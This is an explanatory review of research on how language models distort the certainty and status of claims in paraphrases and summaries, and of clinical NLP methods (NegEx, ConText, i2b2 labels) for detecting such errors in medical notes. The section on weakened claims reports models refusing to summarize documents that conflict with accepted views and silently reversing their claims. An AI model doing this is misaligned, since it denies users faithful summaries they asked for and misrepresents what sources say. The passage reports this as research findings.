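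Belem and colleagues tested whether models tend to strengthen findings simply because the originals are tentative and have little room to become weaker. They compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the tentative findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the certain ones. If lack of room were the whole explanation, the two rates should have been similar.

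Shortening explains part of the tendency to raise certainty. Shorter outputs were more likely to raise it, as one would expect if models drop hedges to save words. But several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of news rewrites that were within one word of the original's length. In those cases the model must have substituted firmer words, such as "Scientists have discovered that".

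Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 shifted certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The full GPT-5.4 shifted it in 46.1%, about the same as the nano version. Only 15.1% of the full model's rewrites became firmer, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. These figures may not hold for the stronger models released since.

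In a further test, closer to summarization than sentence-by-sentence paraphrasing, the five original models paraphrased 500 academic abstracts and condensed each into a single sentence. Certainty shifted in 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that the judge could match between the two texts. That is less than for single sentences, but there were still between 3.1 and 11.3 increases for every decrease. In full radiology findings, certainty shifted in only 2% to 5% of sentences. The researchers treat these results as initial because they have not validated the document-level judge against human annotators.

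### Repeated paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues also had each model repeatedly paraphrase its own output, producing five versions, and compared each version with the original text. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. For radiology, more sentences became firmer as the rewriting continued. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of sentences firmer than the original rose from 20% after one rewrite to 40% after five, and the increase across models ranged from 13 to 20 percentage points. The share that became more tentative stayed roughly flat.

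In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The step from "could be" to "may be" looks harmless, and a checker that compared each version only with the previous one might accept it. Comparing the final version with the original shows that a possibility has become a finding.

Radiology reports may be more vulnerable because they contain more expressions of uncertainty to begin with. The X-ray reports had 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. But the two kinds of text differ in many other ways, so this does not establish the cause.

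### Summaries that make findings too general

Peters and Chin-Yee looked at a related change in ordinary summaries. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, of which 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. Coders marked a text as containing a generalized conclusion if it did at least one of three things:

- made a claim about a whole category without a quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
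- stated a result in the present tense
- recommended an action

The table gives the results for 100 abstracts from medical journals. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Generalized conclusions, plain prompt | Generalized conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
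| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Across all the abstracts and models, the odds of containing a generalized conclusion were twice as high for summaries as for the original abstracts. They were about nine times as high for ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 39 times as high for Llama 3.3's. Summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The tests ended in March 2025, and all the models tested are now old.

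Odds ratios sound larger than the differences they describe. With the plain prompt, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's 100 summaries contained a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts, which is a little over three times as many. The odds were 65 to 35 for the summaries and 20 to 80 for the abstracts, which gives an odds ratio of more than seven.

The coding shows only that a summary is broader than its source, not that the broader claim is wrong. Scientists often state well-supported results in the present tense, and many of the generalized conclusions kept hedges such as "suggests" or "may". Someone who asked only for a summary still has reason to object, since the paper's narrower wording may reflect the limits of its evidence.

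### Instructions and settings

Telling a model to preserve certainty helps somewhat. Belem and colleagues added three short instructions, one at a time, to the prompts for scientific text: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average share of rewrites that changed the degree of certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. With only the first two, rewrites still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Adding the third made increases and decreases roughly equal.

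In the summarization study, Peters and Chin-Yee found that a general request for accuracy raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by 90%, although the table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet improving. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracies makes a model more likely to produce them, much as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but nobody has tested this. A simpler possibility is that a request for accuracy doesn't include an instruction to keep the past tense or the sample size.

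The two studies also conflict on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. In one study, this setting raised certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims firmer. In the other, it cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so neither result supports a general rule about which temperature to use.

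### Human writers do it too

Press officers and journalists also strengthen findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that people inflate around 30% of scientific findings when reporting them in the media. Scientists often word their own results broadly too. Of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's full sample, 54% already contained a generalized conclusion, though the evidence may have justified many of these.

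The best direct comparison of AI and human summaries uses *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. For the same 100 articles, the odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But these experts are unusually careful writers, and a university press office trying to attract attention would probably overgeneralize more.

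The evidence about journalists is weaker. The scientific findings in the certainty study came with news sentences that people had written about them. The same LLM judge found a shift in 23.9% of these sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites. Belem and colleagues caution that this isn't a controlled comparison, since the journalists may have had more context and different aims. The study also kept only pairs of findings and news sentences that earlier annotators had rated as a close match in content, which could have removed some of the worst human distortions.

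### When models weaken a claim

Models also shift certainty downward, especially when a source contradicts what they learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, in nearly identical wording, but one claim agrees with accepted knowledge or norms and the other conflicts with them. A faithful one-sentence summary should report either claim as written. The researchers measured how much less often a model did so for the conflicting claim.

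With a plain prompt, every model tested summarized agreeing documents faithfully more often than conflicting ones, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarized 99.0% of the agreeing documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. It nearly disappeared on historical, political and other contested topics, where the models had no settled answer.

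Besides weakening conflicting claims, models sometimes reversed them or refused to summarize the documents. On safety-related topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of them, which is far worse for a reader than a hedge. An earlier version did so in only 6.2%. The two versions differed by a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

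Hedging was the main kind of unfaithfulness when seven models summarized 328 real health-misinformation posts. With a plain prompt, 37.2% to 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful by the study's definition, and silent reversals almost disappeared. But that definition is questionable here. Under the grading instructions, phrases such as "according to the document" and "the passage states" count as hedging because they distance the summary from the claim. In the FactBank tradition, those phrases correctly identify who holds the view. "The post says that vitamin C cures cancer" is a better summary than "Vitamin C cures cancer". "The post alleges", however, adds doubt that the post did not express. The published rate counts both kinds of phrase, so it probably overstates how often models weakened a claim.

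A model can also report a claim as written and then add a separate note saying the claim is wrong. Zahraei and colleagues count this as faithful. They also told models to report only what the document states and add no judgment of their own. The instruction improved most models' overall scores but lowered the scores of five of the 15. For Gemma 3 12B, faithfulness on social topics fell by 26.3 points, partly because the instruction prohibited the separate notes it had been adding.

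This kind of weakening doesn't seem to be the upward shift in reverse. Belem and colleagues asked their models whether they supported each scientific claim, and found almost no relationship between a model's answer and how it had changed the claim's certainty. But most of the scientific claims were plausible, while the conflicting documents asserted things a model would firmly reject. A model's prior knowledge may matter only when it conflicts that starkly with the text.

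### When a shift counts as an error

The annotators' low agreement is a reason to doubt the largest distortion figures. If people comparing two texts can't agree on which states a finding more firmly, someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to be misled in a predictable way.

But people disagree mainly about pairs that hardly differ, so the alpha of 0.25 doesn't mean that every change in certainty is subjective. Three of the certainty study's researchers labeled 150 artificial pairs themselves. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.74 where the wording was deliberately stronger or weaker, and only 0.22 where it was meant to be equal. The coders in Peters and Chin-Yee's study agreed more, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, because they looked for specific features such as tense instead of judging an overall impression.

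Small changes in wording affect readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research findings, each worded as a general statement, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale, and they rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than the general ones and the hedged versions 0.30 points lower. When asked how best to report a typical result, 64% chose "This study suggests" and only 6% chose the general statement. ChatGPT-5 was asked the same question repeatedly and chose the general statement 52% of the time.

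Copying the tense is not always enough. One participant in the same study said that "was an effective treatment" could mean that it "used to be effective but now it is not". "The treatment was effective in this trial" avoids that misreading.

For a single summary, the test used earlier for omissions works better than a rating of confidence. The summary fails if it could be false while the original is true. Changing "could represent pneumonia" to "shows pneumonia" therefore fails, even if few annotators notice. Changing "may serve" to "could function as" passes, although that pair confused the LLM judge. Changing "suggests" to "shows" is a borderline case that a checker should flag for a person to review.

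When comparing models, it makes sense to count slight shifts too, and to report increases and decreases separately. Random disagreements about individual pairs should largely cancel out over hundreds of them, but a consistent shift toward certainty will not. This works only if the judge is equally likely to report false increases and false decreases. GPT-5.4 mini reported nine false increases and four false decreases, which are too few to settle whether it meets that condition. Anyone using this method should first test the judge on a large set of pairs with no real difference in certainty.

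## How clinical text systems label the status of a statement

Medical researchers were working on status errors long before language models wrote summaries, because a medical record names many conditions that the patient does not have. Doctors write down illnesses they have ruled out, illnesses the patient has recovered from, diseases that run in the family and symptoms that should bring the patient back to the hospital. A program that searches the record for the word "pneumonia" finds every mention, including those where the patient does not have it.

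Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues measured how common negated conditions are in clinical reports (*Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, 2001). They ran a simple program over 42,160 reports that doctors at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center dictated in July 2000. The program marked 39% to 83% of clinical observations as absent, depending on the type of report. It marked 75% of mentions of pneumonia and 98% of mentions of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) as absent. Physicians checked 813 observations that the program had marked as absent and agreed with the program on 97% of them.

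Clinical researchers call this kind of label an assertion status. The simplest schemes have only "present" and "absent", while later ones add labels for possible conditions, past conditions and conditions in someone other than the patient.

### NegEx

The Pittsburgh program was a version of NegEx, which the same group introduced in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (2001). NegEx does not analyze grammar. Other software first marks the findings and diseases in a sentence, and NegEx then looks for phrases such as "no", "denies" and "without" in either of two patterns:

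- negation phrase, up to five words, condition ("no signs of pneumonia")
- condition, up to five words, negation phrase ("pneumonia is unlikely")

If either pattern fits, NegEx labels the condition as absent. It uses a separate list of pseudo-negations, such as "not ruled out" and "gram-negative", to ignore phrases that only look like denials.

NegEx's five-word window is a compromise between catching absent conditions and avoiding false "absent" labels. An older program at the same center used six negation phrases and negated everything from the phrase to the end of the sentence. On 1,235 findings and diseases that physicians had labeled, the older program caught 88.3% of the absent ones, but only 68.4% of its "absent" labels were correct. NegEx caught 77.8%, and 84.5% of its "absent" labels were correct.

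Even a short window can include a condition that the negation doesn't apply to. Chapman and colleagues give the example "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia," in which the patient does have sinus tachycardia (a fast heartbeat). Only four words separate "no" from "sinus tachycardia", so by the published rule NegEx would mark both the infiltrates and the tachycardia as absent.

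### ConText

*ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extended the method to time and person. It gives each condition three labels, each with a default value that applies unless a trigger term changes it.

| Feature | Default | Other value | Some trigger terms | Some terms that end the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | affirmed | negated | no, not, denies, without | but, however, although |
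| Time | recent | historical | history, previous | presenting, currently, today |
| Time | recent | hypothetical | if, return, as needed | patient, his, her, because |
| Person | patient | other | mother, father, aunt | patient, his, her, presents |

For each feature, the algorithm works through a sentence as follows:

1. Find the next trigger term. If it belongs to a pseudo-trigger, such as "no increase" or "history taking", skip it.
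2. Set the scope, which is the stretch of text the trigger affects. Normally this runs from the trigger to the end of the sentence.
3. If the scope contains a termination term, end the scope just before that term.
4. Change the label of every condition inside the scope.

A few triggers come after the condition, and their scope runs back toward the start of the sentence, as in "viral infection is ruled out", an example from *ContextD*, a Dutch version of the algorithm. Some triggers also have their own scope. "Previous" affects only the next term, while the heading "Past Medical History" affects its whole section.

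When ConText's lists lack the right trigger, it falls back on its defaults and labels a denied condition as affirmed, a past illness as recent, and a relative's disease as the patient's.

### One note, labeled by hand

Here is an invented note from an emergency department:

> He denies fever but reports a cough. History of pneumonia, currently wheezing. His father had emphysema. Return if he develops chest pain. He had a collapsed lung in 2019.

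In the first sentence, "denies" is a negation trigger. The word "but" ends its scope before the cough, so only the fever is negated. In the second, "history" marks the pneumonia as historical, and "currently" ends the scope before the wheezing. "Father" marks the emphysema as someone else's. "Return" marks the chest pain as hypothetical because no termination term comes between them.

The last sentence contains no trigger. Neither "had" nor "in 2019" is on the 2007 list, so the collapsed lung keeps all three defaults.

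| Condition | Negation | Time | Person | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | negated | recent | patient | yes |
| Cough | affirmed | recent | patient | yes |
| Pneumonia | affirmed | historical | patient | yes |
| Wheezing | affirmed | recent | patient | yes |
| Emphysema | affirmed | recent | other | person yes, time unclear |
| Chest pain | affirmed | hypothetical | patient | yes |
| Collapsed lung | affirmed | recent | patient | no, it was in 2019 |

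A programmer could add "in" followed by a year to the trigger list, but that would not help with "He had a collapsed lung as a student."

The result for the fourth sentence also depends on its exact wording. If the doctor had written "Return if his cough worsens or he develops chest pain," the word "his" would immediately end the scope of "return", and ConText would record chest pain as a current symptom. Chapman, Chu and Dowling found a similar error in their test, where "her" cut short the scope of "return".

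In the 2007 version, "historical" covers any condition that began at least 14 days before the visit, whether or not it has ended. "History of asthma" would get the same label as "history of pneumonia", even though the asthma is probably ongoing.

### Scores for negation, time and person

Chapman, Chu and Dowling tested ConText on 1,620 conditions in 90 emergency department reports, using one physician's labels as the reference. Recall is the share of true cases that ConText found, and precision is the share of its labels that were right.

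| Label | True cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 773 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Hypothetical | 40 | 82.5% | 94.3% |
| Historical | 98 | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| Someone else's | 8 | 50.0% | 100% |

Eight cases are too few to say much about the last row, and the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 22% to 78%. A single accuracy figure is a poor guide because a program that assigned every condition to the patient would be right 99.5% of the time on this test but would miss every case of a relative's disease.

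Past conditions were harder to label than negated ones, partly because doctors use "history" loosely. It can refer to years of lung disease or, as in "no history of nasal congestion", to the past few days. Other past conditions, like the collapsed lung in the invented note, had no trigger.

That order of difficulty does not hold everywhere. *SIFR annotator* describes a French version tested on death certificates and hospital notes. It reports F1 scores of 88.9% and 91.7% for historical conditions, 83.7% to 86.3% for negated conditions, and 79.2% to 90.9% for conditions that belonged to someone other than the patient.

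Scores also fall when a rule set moves to new text. Shi and Hurdle (2019), in *FastContext*, ran an older ConText program with its original rules on 16,750 conditions from a different collection of notes. Its F1 for negation was only 61.6%. The usual remedy is to add rules, but someone has to read enough of the new hospital's notes to know which ones to add. Writing them is easy. In FastContext, each rule is a line containing a phrase, a direction, a role, a label and a maximum distance in words.

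### The six i2b2 labels

In 2010, the i2b2 project and the US Department of Veterans Affairs ran a shared task in which research teams labeled the medical problems in the same set of notes. Researchers still use its data. The test set now available has 12,592 problems in 256 notes, according to *Combining Contextualized Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*. The examples below are invented.

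| Label | Example | Problems in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Present | "She has pneumonia." | 8,622 |
| Absent | "No sign of pneumonia." | 2,594 |
| Possible | "This may be pneumonia." | 652 |
| Hypothetical | "Return if you develop a fever." | 445 |
| Conditional | "Short of breath when climbing stairs." | 148 |
| Associated with someone else | "Her mother had a stroke." | 131 |

The list has no "historical" label. A labeler who reads "He had a collapsed lung in 2019" has to choose among the six labels, and "present" is probably the closest. A program could therefore score perfectly on this task and still be unable to tell a past condition from a current one. To check a summary for outdated conditions, a system needs a separate time label, as ConText has.

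Each problem also gets only one of the six labels, although five concern how firmly the note asserts the problem or when it would arise, and the sixth concerns whose problem it is. In "Her father may have had emphysema", the problem is both possible and someone else's, so a single label must omit one of those facts. *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives* describes a 2012 i2b2 task that marked each event as positive or negative and, separately, as factual, conditional, possible or proposed.

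### Which labels are hardest

*Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compares rule-based, fine-tuned and general-purpose systems on the i2b2 test set. The table shows some of the results, where 1 is a perfect score and a dash means no score.

| System | Present | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Conditional | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegEx | – | 0.897 | – | – | – | – |
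| ContextualAssertion, newer rules | – | 0.929 | 0.708 | – | – | 0.835 |
| AssertionDL, a small neural network | 0.941 | 0.898 | 0.672 | 0.761 | 0.599 | 0.886 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.590 | 0.913 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.911 | – | 0.943 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.677 | – | 0.805 |
| Azure AI Text Analytics | – | 0.761 | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
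| AWS Comprehend Medical | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.659 | 0.617 | – | 0.737 |

"Conditional" was the hardest label. No system scored above 0.6 on it, and one that learned from only a few examples scored 0.293. The two large language models have no score because the researchers left the label out or merged it with "hypothetical", which it resembles.

"Possible" came next. Every system scored on both labels did worse on "possible" than on problems of other people, even though the test set has five times as many possible problems, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the lower scores. A more likely explanation is that notes usually identify relatives with a plain noun such as "mother", whereas doubt comes in degrees. The people who compared levels of certainty in the rewriting experiments had the same difficulty.

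The ranking of the systems is less certain than the ranking of the labels. Kocaman and colleagues all work for John Snow Labs, which sells software containing several of the models they tested, including the fine-tuned ones that ranked highest. Those models had been trained on i2b2 notes. GPT-4o was given a prompt instead, and it received altered text because the data license forbids sending the original notes to a cloud service. The researchers scored the Azure and AWS services only on problems those services had found themselves. They also could not match 616 of the 2,594 absent problems to NegEx's output, so NegEx's apparent lead over GPT-4o on "absent" may not be real.

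Even so, the fine-tuned models now seem better than rules on notes like the ones they trained on. In 2024, *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* found no clear evidence that statistical methods outperformed ConText, but the fine-tuned models' scores weaken that view. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of what the strongest general models of December 2026 could do with the same prompt.

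The fine-tuned Llama was more accurate than AssertionDL but slower. It took 294 seconds to label 100 problems on a graphics processor, while AssertionDL took three seconds on an ordinary processor.

### The 84.3% ceiling

In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) estimated how much a system loses by ignoring assertion status. The benchmark has 400 questions about 43 hospital patients. To answer them, Stinard built a system that extracts facts from each patient's notes and stores each fact with an assertion label. Of 3,943 facts linked to the notes, 618 (15.7%) had a label other than "present": 442 were absent, 94 possible, 71 historical, eight conditional and three hypothetical.

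The argument for a ceiling runs as follows. A system without labels knows that a note mentions pneumonia but has no information about its status. It must therefore treat every mention of pneumonia alike. Its best guess is "present", the most common label, and that guess is wrong for every fact with a different label. If f is the share of such facts, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − f = 1 − 618/3,943 = 84.3%

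The arithmetic is right, but "present" is not always the best guess. If a record mentions a collapsed lung five times, four of them to rule it out, guessing "absent" every time is right four times and guessing "present" is right only once. In the Pittsburgh reports with the most negation, where the program marked 83% of observations as absent, labeling everything absent would have been right far more often than labeling everything present. The correct ceiling for a condition is the share of its most common label. The 84.3% figure is the score of a system that labels everything present, and the correct ceiling, averaged over all conditions, can't be lower than that and may be higher.

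The argument also applies only to systems that have lost the surrounding words, such as some older databases that store only a list of condition codes. A language model that reads "denies chest pain" sees the words that give the status, even if nobody has labeled it. The model may still get the status wrong, but the formula does not limit its accuracy.

Stinard also reports that 1,428 of 12,379 individual mentions (11.5%) were not plainly present, so counting mentions instead of facts would put the plainly present share at 88.5%. The labels come from Stinard's own rule-based classifier, not from physicians. The classifier has a family-history label, but none of the 618 facts has it. If any of the remaining facts are relatives' diseases, the true share of facts not plainly present is higher.

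The classifier's most common error was labeling present conditions as "possible", which has the opposite effect and lowers the 84.3% figure. Stinard, an emergency physician, labeled 189 mentions without seeing the classifier's answers and agreed with it on 169. In 11 of the 20 disagreements, Stinard read the condition as present, but the classifier had marked it "possible" because of a nearby phrase such as "likely" or "concerning for". The classifier found every truly possible condition in the sample, but only half of its "possible" labels were right. If the same were true of the 94 facts it labeled "possible", about 47 of them would be present, and the figure would rise from 84.3% to about 85.5%.

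Some of these mistakes come from attaching a hedge to the wrong thing. In "edema, likely due to noncompliance", the doctor is sure about the swelling and unsure only about its cause, but the classifier marked the swelling itself as uncertain. It also treated "history of heart failure" as a condition that was over, though doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic one. Stinard had used the classifier's labels to generate the benchmark's reference answers, so those answers contained such errors too. Stinard's audit found that 56% of the reference answers it covered were not fully correct.

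Correct labels don't guarantee better answers either. Adding assertion labels to the retrieved facts raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on negation questions from 66.4% to 89.1%, but lowered its score on questions about the order of events from 55% to 10%. The scores came from an automatic keyword count that agreed with a physician only 54.2% of the time, so the exact sizes of these changes are doubtful. But the drop is large, and Stinard plausibly explains that the model listed the labels when it should have worked out the sequence.

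### Using labels to check a summary

The same labels can turn into a check on a summary. The method, called label-and-compare here, has four steps:

1. Find the conditions in the record and in the summary, and match different names for the same one, such as "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath".
2. Label every mention on both sides for firmness, time and person.
3. If the record mentions a condition more than once, decide which status the summary should report.
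4. Compare the labels and flag any difference for a person to review.

Suppose a model summarizes the invented note as "Cough, wheezing, chest pain and a collapsed lung. History of pneumonia and emphysema. No fever." Every condition comes from the note, but three are wrong. With ConText as the labeler, the comparison looks like this:

| Condition | Label in the note | Label in the summary | Result |
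|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | negated | negated | passes |
| Cough and wheezing | recent | recent | passes |
| Pneumonia | historical | historical | passes |
| Chest pain | hypothetical | recent | flagged, correctly |
| Emphysema | someone else's | patient's, historical | flagged, correctly |
| Collapsed lung | recent (should be historical) | recent | passes, wrongly |

The check catches the errors about chest pain and emphysema, which a search for matching words would not detect. It misses the error about the collapsed lung because ConText makes the same mistake in labeling the note that the model made in the summary. If the summary had correctly said "history of a collapsed lung", the check would have flagged it, because its historical label would conflict with the wrong label on the note.

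A labeler has to be considerably more accurate than the check it supports, because the check compares two labels, one from the summary and one from the record. If the labeler is right on 90% of mentions and its errors on the two sides are independent, it labels both sides of a pair correctly only 81% of the time. In a summary with 30 conditions, about six pairs would contain at least one wrong label. Copied wording reduces the effect of these errors, since identical phrases usually get identical labels, right or wrong. The risk is greatest where the summary has reworded the record, which is also where a statement's certainty is most likely to have changed.

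Status labels can be compared only for conditions named in both the record and the summary. If the summary fabricates a disease or omits one, there is no second label to compare, so these errors need a separate check.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Records often contradict themselves. A triage nurse writes "no fever", a doctor records a fever that night, and the discharge instructions mention fever as a reason to return. If the check accepts a summary that agrees with any of these mentions, almost any statement about the fever passes. If it uses only the last mention, it treats the fever as hypothetical. NegEx had a crude version of this problem within single sentences, because it treated every mention of a condition in a sentence as negated if one was. In one of the study's examples, doctors took precautions because a patient was neutropenic (short of white blood cells), and two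 days later the patient no longer was, but NegEx reported only the negation.

ConText's developers built it as part of a larger system that combined mentions of a condition. The system's next stage resolved contradictions, removed other people's conditions and classified each of 55 conditions as acute, chronic or absent. On 30 reports, the system made 51 errors, 22 of them from ConText, and it agreed closely with physicians (kappa 0.85). Chapman, Chu and Dowling suggest that repetition in the records made up for some of ConText's mistakes. A summary usually mentions a condition only once, so no other mention can make up for a labeling mistake.

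Combining mentions gets harder when a patient's status changes. Suppose doctors suspect a blood clot on Monday and a scan rules it out on Tuesday. "Possible clot" and "no clot" are both correct labels for their day, so a discharge summary that lists a possible clot still matches Monday's note. To catch the error, a check must use the date of each mention and let a later test result replace an earlier suspicion. Always trusting the newest note would be unsafe, because doctors sometimes copy old text into new notes.

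The amount of text given to the labeler also matters. Kocaman and colleagues found that their fine-tuned Llama did better with two sentences on either side of a condition than with the whole document. That short window is sensible for labeling one mention, but five sentences from Monday's note can't include the results of Tuesday's scan, so a later step has to combine the two.

Some statuses are only implied. "Afebrile" means no fever, and a pulse of 75 means the heart isn't racing, but neither contains a negation phrase, so the system around ConText had special rules for both. Other inferences are less certain. A prescription for metformin suggests diabetes, but doctors also prescribe it for other reasons, so a summary that lists diabetes on that basis presents a guess as a diagnosis. If the record never mentions diabetes, the check has no label to compare with the summary's.

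Labels like these also don't record who made a statement. In both ConText and the i2b2 scheme, "patient denies alcohol use" and "blood test negative for alcohol" can both be labeled "absent". A summary that turns the first into "no alcohol use" would pass a check based on these labels, even though it presents the patient's own account as established fact. The "person" label records who has the condition, so catching this error would require another label for the source of the statement.

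## Status errors in AI-written clinical summaries

Clinics and hospitals use two main kinds of AI-written summary. An AI scribe records a visit and drafts the doctor's note from the conversation. A chart summarizer condenses existing notes in the patient's record into a document such as a discharge summary. Clinicians have graded thousands of sentences from these tools, but they usually classify errors as invented, wrong or missing information. Published error rates therefore seldom show how often a model changed the status of a true statement or attributed it to the wrong person.

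### Visit notes and chart summaries

A scribe first turns the recording into a transcript. A language model then sorts the transcript into a template, often a SOAP note: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in dentistry and other healthcare, points out that transcription only has to be faithful to what people said, while sorting requires judgment about what is relevant and what the note can leave out.

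An AI scribe can introduce status errors when it writes up a visit, because doctors think aloud and relatives may mention their own medical history. In an invented example, a doctor tells a man with a swollen toe, "This could be gout or an infection. If it's gout, we could start allopurinol later." His daughter adds, "I had gout, and colchicine upset my stomach." The scribe might write, "Gout. Started allopurinol. Colchicine upsets his stomach." The first sentence turns one item in a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes) into a confirmed disease. The second records a possible later treatment as already started, and the third records the daughter's drug reaction as her father's. A template with an "assessment" heading adds to the risk, because the model may fill it with a diagnosis before the doctor has settled on one.

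A chart summarizer has to reconcile notes from different days, because a summary that copies an entry accurately can still report the wrong status. The problem list may still include pneumonia from three years ago. A doctor may have copied Monday's "awaiting scan" into Wednesday's note, although the scan took place on Tuesday. The admission note may propose a drug that the team later decided against.

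Some chart summarizers link key details to the notes they came from. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes one for heart failure that works through a fixed set of questions about the disease, extracts the answers from the record and then writes the summary. The links make it easy to confirm that Monday's note mentions a drug, but they are less useful for discovering a cancellation in Tuesday's note.

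### A study of 12,999 sentences

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. They did this under 18 experimental setups, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

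Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors rated 84 of those (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The notes also omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of those omissions (16.7%) were major.

A status error should count as a hallucination in this study, since the transcript does not support it. But the researchers sorted hallucinations into fabrications (82), negations (56), contextual errors (33) and errors of cause (20), with no category for errors about time, uncertainty or person. The negations mostly contradicted what someone had said, so they are close to one kind of status error, the reversal of a finding or instruction. Negations affected 0.43% of sentences. Other status errors may have been counted as contextual errors, but the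 researchers published no separate rate for them or for attribution errors.

The 1.47% also depends on the mix of experiments. In one, the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This setup produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, while an ordinary structured prompt produced nine from the same number of notes.

One of the best prompts instructed the model to label each problem's status as active, suspected, confirmed, past or unknown, and to identify the source of any history that did not come from the patient. Compared with the ordinary structured prompt, it reduced major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. Asgari and colleagues changed several other instructions at the same time, so it is unknown how much the status labels helped.

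### One hundred emergency visits

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) allows a partial count of status errors. The researchers had the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 summarize the main clinician's note from each of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note. They called a statement inaccurate if the note contradicted it, and a hallucination if the note had no corresponding information.

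Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors or omissions. Inaccuracies appeared in 10%, hallucinations in 42% and omissions in 47%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, those three figures were 36%, 64% and 50%. Most status errors should fall under "inaccuracy", because the correct version is in the note. The researchers listed all ten of GPT-4's inaccuracies by type, with an example of each. The last column is an interpretation of those examples.

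| Inaccuracy | Count | What changed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong follow-up details, such as an appointment already booked reported as advice to get one | 3 | time |
| Wrong examination findings, such as a negative test reported as positive | 2 | absent became present |
| Interim plan reported as the final plan | 2 | time |
| Painkiller ordered but never given | 1 | planned became done |
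| Abnormal scan reported as normal | 1 | present became absent |
| Former drinker who never smoked reported as a former smoker | 1 | content |

At least six of the ten inaccuracies were status errors, and as many as nine if the unpublished examples resemble the published ones. Each inaccuracy was in a different summary, so six to nine summaries in 100 had a status error. The true number could be higher. For instance, the residents classed "Patient did not receive Nitro spray in ED" as a hallucination, but it is unclear from the comment whether the note had mentioned the spray as a plan or as an earlier treatment.

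None of the ten was clearly an attribution error. But each summary came from a single note by one clinician, so the model had few chances to confuse speakers and never had to choose between an old note and a new one.

### Seven commercial scribes

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven AI scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. Actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers played the same recordings to every scribe. Every scribe made errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and hallucinations 7.8%.

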